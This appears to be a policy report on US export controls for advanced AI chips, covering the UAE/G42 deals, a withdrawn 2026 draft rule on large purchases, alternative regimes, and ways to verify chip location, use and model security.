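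The publicly known duties come mainly from general rules, such as the requirement to keep export records for five years and the customer checks in the November 2026 rule. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to look for diversion. The AI Diffusion Rule was far more specific about data center security, requiring annual outside assessments and twice-yearly chip counts.

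The lack of published duties is more serious because G42 can receive chips without a license. BIS can attach conditions to chips shipped under a license, but the July rule sets no security standard for those G42 receives without a license. The May 2025 framework or a private understanding with G42 may set such a standard, but if so, the public has no way to know what it requires. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export controls lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know everything the agreements contain or how they are linked.

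### The case for the deals

The Trump administration mainly argues that the Gulf states will build large data centers anyway, so American companies should supply and run them. If most of the chips go to Microsoft, Oracle and other American operators, the US government has legal authority over the companies that control them. Gulf customers will also get used to American chips and software. Trump's adviser David Sacks warned that refusing to sell would push the region toward Huawei.

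The warning is overstated, because Huawei could not have filled the campus in Abu Dhabi. Even if all 500,000 chips a year were B200s, they would have the computing power of more than 1.1 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production this year. Huawei could still have supplied smaller projects, and China could have offered other kinds of cooperation. G42's break with Huawei and its sale of Chinese investments were gains for Washington, and neither would probably have happened without the prospect of American chips.

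The Gulf also has money and electricity, which American AI companies need. Amit Jain, the chief executive of the California video company Luma AI, told Semafor that the Saudi approvals had removed the biggest uncertainty about moving work there. Luma planned to run its finished models in the kingdom within weeks. Luma was not a neutral customer, because Humain had just led a $900 million investment in it, but Humain also has an unnamed American client, which suggests that other companies are interested. In March 2026, the administration used the deals as a model for a draft rule on very large chip purchases.

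### The objections

Critics doubt that G42 and other Emirati companies have fully cut their ties to China. The UAE trades heavily with China and has bought some Chinese military equipment, and its ports and free trade zones make it well suited to rerouting goods. BIS acknowledged in July that the country's transport links could be used to divert goods, though it praised the Emirati authorities' work to prevent this. No public evidence shows that G42 has diverted chips since Microsoft invested, but this is only modestly reassuring because so few reports on the chips' locations have been published.

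**Offshoring.** While chips are in short supply, every chip installed in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data center cannot use. Requiring the UAE to finance equally large data centers in the United States only partly addresses this objection, because money can pay for buildings and power plants but cannot increase the number of chips TSMC can make this year. The requirement also adds nothing if the American data centers would have found investors anyway. The AI Diffusion Rule had addressed the problem more directly by limiting how much computing power American cloud companies could place abroad.

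In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The risk of such attacks is the strongest objection to putting one of the world's largest computing clusters in the region. A company can move software to another country within hours if it has spare capacity there, but it cannot easily replace hundreds of thousands of chips. The war also made the United States more dependent on Emirati help, which BIS cited when it relaxed the controls. The administration gave more weight to gratitude for that help than to the danger of attack.

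**The Trump family's business.** Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX as well as G42. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. World Liberty promises to redeem each token for a dollar. Until then, it keeps the buyer's dollar and can earn interest on it. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

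One sentence in the July rule renewed the controversy by promising favorable review for chip exports involving MGX. Senator Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest and says the president's children manage his businesses.

No public evidence proves that the UAE received chips in exchange for these investments, and the New York Times found none when it investigated the Binance deal in 2025. There are also ordinary reasons to favor MGX, a major investor in American AI companies and data centers, but BIS gave no reason for doing so in the rule. The president's family stood to profit from a business partner whose companies needed his government's approval, which is a serious conflict of interest even if it never changed a decision.

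### Leverage after the licenses

A license requirement lets Washington refuse each new shipment. Washington has given up that check for approved recipients in the UAE, so it would now have to act to stop exports to them, rather than just withhold approval. It can still do so quickly. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment and made it effective the day it was announced, and it could remove a company from the list in the same way. It could also put an Emirati company on the Entity List.

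Chips that have already arrived are much harder to control, because they would keep working if relations broke down and the United States could not recover them without Emirati cooperation. US leverage therefore comes mostly from future supply. This leverage can be powerful, because AI companies want each new generation of chips and need replacement parts for the old ones, but it weakens as more chips are installed. BIS gained more from G42 when the company had almost no advanced chips than it is likely to gain once Stargate UAE has all of its chips.

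This makes the April 6, 2027 deadline the most useful part of the July rule for Washington. It falls before most of the planned campus can be finished, and G42 will lose license-free access unless BIS renews it. The UAE's government agencies and the eight American companies have no such deadline.

The UAE has leverage too. Emirati investors hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and EnterpriseAM notes that Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, both investors in G42, have influence in Washington and an interest in continued chip shipments. The United States also relies on military bases in the country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf companies' relationships with Nvidia now rest on agreements between governments and should survive Jensen Huang's departure. Those agreements would make it hard for BIS to punish G42 for a breach as it would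 an ordinary importer, because cutting off the chips would also affect investments, bases and the war with Iran.

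## Should very large chip purchases require an agreement between governments?

No US rule requires a foreign government to make an agreement with Washington before a company in its country buys a very large number of AI chips. The Commerce Department drafted such a rule in early 2026 but withdrew it on March 13. It still makes agreements one country at a time. The latest, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes, allows exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.)

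A general requirement for agreements between governments makes the most sense as a way to get security commitments from the few countries that will host the largest clusters. It makes much less sense for small purchases, or as a way to raise money for American data centers.

### The draft of March 2026

The draft would have required US permission for almost every export of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions became stricter as purchases grew. Alper and Nellis described them for Reuters from a document they had seen. Bloomberg's account, which TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarizes, differs in several ways:

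| Size of purchase | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | May need a license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that keeps them from joining a larger cluster | Fairly simple review, with some exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 | The buyer's government gives assurances | US approval before the company applies for a license |
| Up to 200,000 | US export control officials may also visit | As above |
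| Above 200,000 | Investment in US AI data centers **or** security guarantees | Allied countries only; the host government makes strict security commitments **and** "matching" investments in US AI |

Bloomberg's thresholds refer to GB300s that one company owns in one country. Alper and Nellis gave only a number of chips.

The accounts disagree most about when the buyer's government gets involved. Reuters reported that this would happen for orders of up to 100,000 chips, presumably starting at about 1,000, while Bloomberg reported that it would happen only above 200,000. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which draws on the press reports, predicted that companies in Bloomberg's middle tier would have to disclose their business model and the customers renting their chips, and accept inspections by US officials.

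The other disagreement is about what the largest purchases would require. Bloomberg's version is more plausible because, if smaller orders already needed government assurances, requiring only security guarantees for the largest ones would have added little. The draft did not specify how much investment would count as "matching".

Two hundred thousand GB300s would be an enormous purchase. Each 72-chip rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so the racks alone would need about 390 megawatts. Humain's plan, which allots 84 megawatts to 27,000 chips, implies about 620 megawatts, probably because it includes cooling and other equipment. A large nuclear reactor produces less than twice that much power, and half a million American homes use about that much on average. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than a week.

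The draft allowed much larger quantities than the AI Diffusion Rule but covered more countries. By total processing performance (TPP), 100,000 GB300s are more than three times the highest cap that a middle-group government could have negotiated for its whole country. But British and Japanese companies, which could buy without limit under the AI Diffusion Rule, would have needed licenses under the draft.

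The exemption for small purchases was also less generous than its size suggests. A thousand GB300s have twice the TPP of the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly license-free allowance, but software that stopped the buyer from linking them to other chips would have limited how large a model they could help train. The buyer could still have used them to run finished models.

### Why Commerce withdrew it

On March 5, when the first reports appeared, Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that a White House official said the draft reflected neither President Trump's statements on export controls nor his policy of promoting American AI abroad. Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", which is hard to believe because the text was 129 pages long, was BIS's sixth version, and had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires Secretary Lutnick's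 signature. Chemical Facility Security News noted that Commerce had submitted it to the White House budget office as a final rule.

Other agencies had until March 12 to comment, according to Axios' source. Commerce withdrew the rule the next day. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the budget office's notice gave no reason. A US official told Reuters' Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

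The most likely explanation is a disagreement within the administration. A former official suggested this to Freifeld, and it fits the White House's objections a week earlier. It also fits Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, which reported in July 2025 that officials were still arguing about whether to replace the AI Diffusion Rule at all. Industry disliked the draft too, and one industry source called it "diffusion 2.0" in the Axios report. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's 2 percent on the day of the first reports, but moves of that size are common for both companies.

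On March 5, the Commerce Department said that it would not return to President Biden's approach, but that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach it had used with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### Other ways to set conditions

Washington could also relax its controls for chips with built-in security features or join a treaty on who may import advanced chips, as researchers have proposed. The Commerce Department already runs a program that promotes American AI abroad and requires much less of buyers.

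| Design | Who agrees to what | What triggers it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | The buyer's government gives Washington assurances and, for the largest orders, may have to invest | The size of the purchase | Reuters reported no specific penalty, but BIS could refuse further licenses |
| Conditional controls | A chip company shows BIS that its chip has certain security features | Sales above a small yearly limit in countries with a high risk of diversion | BIS can revoke the certificate for that chip model |
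| Secure Chips Agreement | Governments accept international checks on how they regulate advanced AI | Any import of the most advanced chips | The country can no longer import them |
| American AI Exports Program | A group of companies offers a complete AI package that meets Commerce's terms | A voluntary application | The usual penalties for export violations |

#### Conditional controls

Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written for the Institute for Progress, proposed a way to keep smugglers from using shell companies to exploit the AI Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance. Smugglers could set up these companies online within days for a few thousand dollars each. Burga proposed cutting each company's yearly allowance from about 1,700 H100s to about 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, while keeping the old limit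 for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS. Someone who wanted 10,000 uncertified H100s in a year would then have needed 50 shell companies instead of six.

To get a certificate, a chip company would have to show that it and BIS could regularly check whether a chip had moved to a prohibited country, or that the chip would become much less useful for training if it did. It would also have to show that tampering was expensive and either difficult to do or easy to detect. BIS would approve each chip model once, not each shipment, and the company would run or pay for most of the testing. If the company learned that someone had defeated the features, it would have to tell BIS immediately.

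Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS exemption for sensitive data that the sender encrypts to a high standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet this standard. Chip security is harder because the buyer physically possesses the chip and may try to defeat the protection. Burga therefore ruled out using certificates to allow sales to China or Russia.

BIS deleted the license-free allowance in November 2026, as Holland & Knight point out, so the proposal as written no longer has an allowance to amend. BIS could still apply the same idea to its newer requirements, for example by letting a Malaysian bank import a few hundred certified chips without a license. The March draft's exemption for small purchases was already a conditional control of this kind.

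For the largest clusters, certificates are a poor substitute for an agreement. A location check can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not that hackers have stolen a model from the data center or that the government has taken over the building.

#### A Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a plan modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries give up nuclear weapons, accept inspections, and can get help with nuclear power. Each government would regulate the training of the most advanced AI models on its territory, and an international agency would certify the governments that did this properly. Countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

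Under the agreement, governments would first give each advanced chip a unique ID and keep a registry, then track changes of ownership and audit chips at random. Later they would add security features to the chips.

A treaty would treat governments more equally than a series of private deals, because Poland and the UAE would have to pass the same test. A small number of governments could also enforce it. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59.

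But those few governments would have to stop selling to friendly countries that failed the test. Washington would lose much of its freedom to bargain with chip exports. Trump is unlikely to accept that, since Axios reports that he sees them as a bargaining tool. China might also supply countries that stayed out, although Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to do this on a large scale.

As in the Gulf, the penalty would be weakest against a country that had already imported the chips it needed. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

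Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan also assumes that the most advanced models will keep needing huge clusters. If developers learn to train them with far less computing power, or on chips spread across many small sites, controlling imports will achieve much less.

#### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after withdrawing the draft, Commerce announced a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order of July 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) explains that groups of companies could apply to have their products included in a menu that US officials present to foreign buyers. Fudan describes the program and the draft as parallel policies, not stages of one plan.

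The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) requires each package to include hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. An American company must lead the group, and companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join it. Commerce presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That target may be hard to meet for servers built around chips from Taiwan, but missing it does not disqualify a proposal.

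In exceptional cases, the terms also allow a foreign company to provide the models, or the largest share of the hardware, for a package in its home country. For example, a French developer could supply the models for a package sold in France if Commerce decided that this served the US national interest.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November, Commerce chose the first 33 groups and began calling the program "American SI Exports", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

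Groups chosen for the AI Exports Program get faster license reviews, help from US diplomats and referrals for federal financing, but no guarantee of a license. The buyer's government does not have to promise anything to take part. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. They have reason to worry, because an applicant need not name a buyer and Commerce set no limit on how many packages it would approve.

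### What a government can promise

The best argument for an agreement is that governments can make commitments that companies cannot. A data center operator can count its chips and vet its customers, but only a government can prosecute smugglers, share customs records, give US officials the right to enter the country, or promise not to seize the chips.

In the Megaspeed investigation, an agreement between governments could have settled in advance which records Singapore, Malaysia and the United States had to share, and it could have bound the US government too. But access alone would not have been enough, since BIS was slow to act even after Singapore helped it inspect Megaspeed in June 2025.

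An agreement can also be tailored to the country. The UAE has close trade ties with China and has come under drone attack, while Norway has neither problem. A single list of safeguards would probably be too weak for the UAE or too strict for Norway. But separately negotiated terms are hard to compare, especially when governments keep them secret, as in the Gulf. Commerce could reduce this problem by publishing minimum safeguards for all countries and negotiating only the additional ones.

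A general requirement would also increase US leverage. The US currently has little to withhold from India or Poland because their companies can usually import chips without a license. Saif Khan, the former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help the government deal with chip diversion to China and make the largest clusters more secure. But he thought its license requirements were too broad and worried that officials wanted to use them to bargain with allies.

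Commerce can get some of this leverage without a general rule by adding countries to the license list it created in November 2026. This approach is more selective, but a government may not learn that it needs an agreement until after its companies have started building.

### How many agreements would it take?

The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that country-by-country bargaining would overwhelm the government. Whether it would depends mostly on the threshold.

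Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, and about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, according to its figures. If the 2026 chips are distributed in the same proportions, about 1.1 million will go to other countries. That is enough for five purchases of 200,000 chips each, or more than a thousand purchases of 1,000. Officials could probably negotiate five agreements a year, but they could not negotiate hundreds, even if each agreement covered several buyers in the same country.

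In July 2026, officials warned that the Commerce and State Departments already had too few people for their growing work in commercial diplomacy, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The US AI Export Program had received three times as many applications as Commerce expected. Reviewing those applications is simpler than negotiating inspection rights with a foreign government and then checking for years that both sides keep their promises.

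A high threshold is easier to manage but can miss large purchases that are divided among several buyers or sites. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, divided among the government and four business groups. None was due to receive much more than 60,000, so on Bloomberg's description of the draft, the South Korean government would not have needed an agreement. The British company Nscale's plan to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips would probably have stayed below the top tier too, because it divides them among four sites in the United States and Europe. Counting all the chips in a country would catch the South Korean purchases, but then a small company's order could set off negotiations if it pushed the country's total over the threshold.

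### Security or investment?

The demand for investment is the weakest part of the draft. A new data center in Texas does not stop anyone from stealing chips or models in Lisbon. Investment could partly make up for computing power that moves abroad, but that is an economic goal, and it could conflict with security. If a government has spent billions of dollars to meet the investment demand, BIS may find it harder to punish that government's companies for breaking the rules.

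Requiring an agreement would also favor rich countries. Datasection paid about $54,000 per chip for its B200s near Osaka. At that price, 200,000 chips would cost almost $11 billion. If Washington demanded an equal investment, as Bloomberg reported for the UAE, that investment would be more than 3 percent of Portugal's annual economic output. Portugal might be unable to afford it even if it were a safer place for the chips than the UAE.

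Close allies would also have had reason to object to the draft, because even the 18 that President Biden's rule had favored would have had to negotiate for their largest purchases. But the current system isn't equal either, since G42 has much better terms than a Malaysian company. With a published threshold, every government would at least know what it would have to offer.

### What buyers' governments have said

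European officials have objected to limits on quantity more than to security conditions. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, the European Commission argued that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with US ones. The United States promised to try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. This is close to the bargain in the draft, except that the EU negotiated it as a bloc and as part of a wider trade deal.

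Some buyers may care more about sovereignty. Fudan argues that US inspections would turn data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia into American "enclaves", and that operators would have to choose between losing their chip supply and losing their customers' trust. Fudan is a Chinese state university, and China would benefit if other countries rejected American terms. But the concern about customers is reasonable, because a hospital or ministry that rents computing power may not want a foreign government to examine what it does with that power.

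The Asian governments affected by the November 2026 rule have been cooperative in public. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government tracks the chips used in the country and could help US officials check them. He was less worried about chips that companies sell through Singapore, most of which never enter the country. In 2025, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue but used about 1 percent of its chips.

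On November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for users in Singapore to keep their access to advanced US technology. Singapore may therefore end up with an agreement much like those in the March draft, but it is negotiating after the license requirement took effect, and for all its companies instead of one very large buyer.

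## What safeguards could an agreement contain, and can they be verified?

An agreement between governments could guard against four risks: smugglers could move the chips to another country, a barred customer could use them without moving them, thieves could copy the AI models stored with them, or the host government could misuse them. Washington can check where the chips are with methods that mostly exist already, but it can check who is using them only if data centers keep honest records. Inspectors can examine a data center's defenses against theft but can't prove that nobody has copied a model. No device can verify what a host government will do in a crisis.

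*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 technical and administrative methods, based on published research. The table uses those ratings but merges the two lowest levels, for methods that have no working prototype or are only concepts, into "still research". The paper does not rate the items marked with an asterisk, which need no new technology.

| Risk | Usable now | In trials or nearly ready | Still research |
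|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Inspections, analysis of trade records | Chip registry, location by signal delay | Tamper-resistant location hardware |
| Barred customers | Billing records, recognition of training runs at cooperative data centers | Identity checks that work across companies, external limits on cluster size | Meters and connection limits built into chips |
| Theft of models | Guards, staff vetting and network restrictions* | | Hardware protection for models across a whole cluster |
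| Misuse by the host state | Suspension of deliveries, US operators*, reserved capacity* | | Remote off-switches |

### Keeping track of the chips

Inspectors need to know which chips should be in a data center before they can tell whether any are missing. A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. BIS has license applications and export filings, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these show cumulative shipments, not what a data center holds today. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the buyer. Resellers are numerous and often small, so a registry that relied on them would be weakest where smugglers do much of their business. An agreement could commit the host government to making local resellers report their sales.

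With a registry, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a sample of 50 will include at least one missing chip 99.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^50). If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. They recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the staff who meet them and confirm that the equipment works, because prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants deceived inspectors. Live video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. An auditor can tell an employee with a camera which rack to open next, or watch through fixed cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear sites.

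BIS could also ask owners to send in a few randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving them 24 to 48 hours to deliver the chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. In the Megaspeed case, about 50,000 of 136,000 chips were unaccounted for. If the company could not have produced any of those 50,000, a request for ten random chips would have had about a 99 percent chance of revealing a problem. If the missing chips were sitting in a warehouse, Megaspeed could have sent them.

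Nobody has tried this with AI chips. At one American supercomputing center, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the A100s and H100s each year because of faults, so removing chips occasionally should be manageable. Nvidia's newer racks, which wire 72 chips together, would probably be harder to take apart.

#### Location by signal delay

A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with its own secret key. The server then measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

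Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. The signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, though it could be much closer.

A chip that replies to a landmark in Johor, Malaysia, within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of it. That rules out China, because even the southern island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Johor. Any reply faster than about 19 milliseconds would rule out both Hainan and the mainland. But a 10-millisecond reply can't show that the chip is still in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 1,000 kilometers. Moving a chip between these countries has normally required a license since November 2026. In Seoul, a reply would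 have to arrive within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, a Chinese port about 600 kilometers away.

A slow reply reveals very little about a chip's location, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In an extreme example from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 study behind many of the current proposals, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds. That was slightly longer than the round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. By the formula, a chip that took 356 milliseconds to reply could be up to 35,600 kilometers away, which means it could be anywhere on Earth.

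The distance estimate also depends on the assumed signal speed. IAPS found that a signal took 4.665 milliseconds one way between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka. At fiber speed, that delay places the Tokyo chip within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which rules out Shanghai. A cautious regulator could instead assume the speed of light in a vacuum, the physical limit for any signal. That widens the radius to about 1,400 kilometers, which just reaches Shanghai. IAPS expects that this stricter test would often fail to confirm the location of chips whose reported locations are correct, perhaps in more than half of cases.

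More landmarks close to large data centers would reduce these errors. IAPS thought that several dozen would be enough worldwide and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate a higher cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million to update the chips' built-in software. At the price Datasection paid in Osaka, $12.5 million would buy only about 230 B200s.

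Companies already use signal delay to check that data is stored in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the technique with H100s. GPS would be more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake.

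Researchers are working on stronger ways to verify a chip's location. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) describes a method that identifies a chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, it recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes an additional security chip that would check its location using mobile phone networks and could act against a chip in the wrong place.

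#### Why one check is not enough

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining these methods because each misses something. Signal delay works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't reveal a diversion during shipping. Shipping records cover that period, but the companies involved can falsify them. An inspector can examine a chip that is switched off but can't stay in the building all year. They suggest signal delay as the continuous check, with periodic video inspections and on-site visits for risky exports or unexplained results.

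If three independent checks each detect half of all diversions, together they detect 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5^3). But the checks are not fully independent if they all use the same registry, because one false entry could cause all of them to miss a diversion. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its facility inspections failed to reveal a secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s. It then began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, that could include customs data, which analysts can already search for unusual trade routes.

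The paper rates signal delay as "high" in effectiveness, based on its authors' judgment rather than a test. That rating is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that capable adversaries could evade the check. One of the two authors, Erich Grunewald, works at IAPS, which has promoted the method since 2024.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software will let these companies verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. Earlier that month, Nvidia had reportedly begun to require the software for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings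 preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The customer installs a small program on its servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program can't change the servers' settings, and its source code is public. According to a technical description Nvidia published in May, the chips sign measurements of their own configuration, and the service compares these with the expected values every day. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it can't verify the identity of an H100 or H200.

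The description doesn't explain how Nvidia verifies location. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, Reuters reported that it would estimate location from signal delay, about as accurately as an internet address does, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or how location checks will work during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for companies that refuse.

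Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone imported more than that, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million this year. The requirement will increase coverage, but it leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use.

Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery. Its staff have visited data centers, checked contracts and interviewed the people using the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Because Nvidia profits from the sales it is checking, an agreement could require it to send the results directly to BIS and the host government, or to an independent auditor.

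### Checking who uses them

Location checks can't show whether a Chinese company is renting a chip in Johor. The November 2026 rule already makes suppliers ask how data centers screen their customers, and an agreement could make the answers more reliable.

A thorough identity check covers a customer's owners, directors, major shareholders and intended use of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies use software to search corporate records for hidden links to restricted parties. The results depend on the quality of those records, and a host government could help by opening its company registers. Each cloud company can do these checks on its own now, but Ansari rates them as not quite ready because a customer that one company turns away can go to another, and competing companies have no established way to warn each other. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies adopt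 a system similar to the one banks already use to share information about suspected fraud.

#### Reporting large workloads

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need this for billing. An auditor can convert these records into an amount of computing:

Operations = peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

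A customer that uses 700 H100s all year at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Such a customer falls below the November rule's speed threshold, but reports of total operations would reveal it without giving anyone access to its code or data.

The records don't show what the customer was doing. Power use and network traffic can help identify it, because their patterns differ between training and other computing. Ansari cites a system that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in a cooperative setting. Researchers have not systematically tested such systems against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at 95 percent accuracy, false alarms would be common. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs were training runs, the system would flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 50 of the other 990 jobs.

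Methods that would provide better evidence are not ready yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring all traffic between a cluster and the outside world so that an inspector can check the operator's account of what the cluster did. Another idea is to build a meter into each chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these meters, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started now, the meters would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

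#### Limits on linking chips

An agreement could let a buyer have many chips but prevent it from combining them into one large machine. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists two ways to do this: selling the chips in fixed sets, or restricting how much data they can exchange. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a set of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything else.

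This works because training needs far more communication than answering users does. An answer is a few kilobytes of text, but chips that train a model together must share their adjustments to its parameters, which come to about two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, one exchange would take more than half an hour, and a conventional training run needs many thousands of them. If the set contained H100s, it would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations by itself.

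Network equipment outside the chips could enforce limits on communication between chips fairly soon, and inspectors could examine the cables. Limits built into the chips don't exist yet. Both kinds of limit will become less useful as developers learn to train models with less communication. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The limits would also do little to stop a barred customer from running trained models, and they would prevent an honest buyer from training a large model of its own.

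### Protecting models from theft

An agreement could set a required level of security for any data center that holds advanced models. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels in 2024, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each level combines three kinds of protection:

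- Physical security includes guards, locked racks, cameras and checks on equipment that leaves the building.
- Personnel security includes background checks and a rule that nobody works alone on the most sensitive machines.
- Network security limits who can connect to the machines and what data can leave them.

Network limits are the hardest safeguard to reconcile with running a business. For a one-terabyte model, the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted connections faster than about 64 kilobytes per second. That speed carries around 10,500 English words per second, enough for about 210 simultaneous answers at 50 words per second each. A data center with thousands of users needs a faster connection and software that lets answers out but not the model.

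Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one very secure data center and monitoring that building closely. Chips can also process data in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. This protection would be very useful in a country whose government Washington doesn't fully trust, but Ansari rates it as still at the research stage because existing versions can't cover the large clusters that train advanced models.

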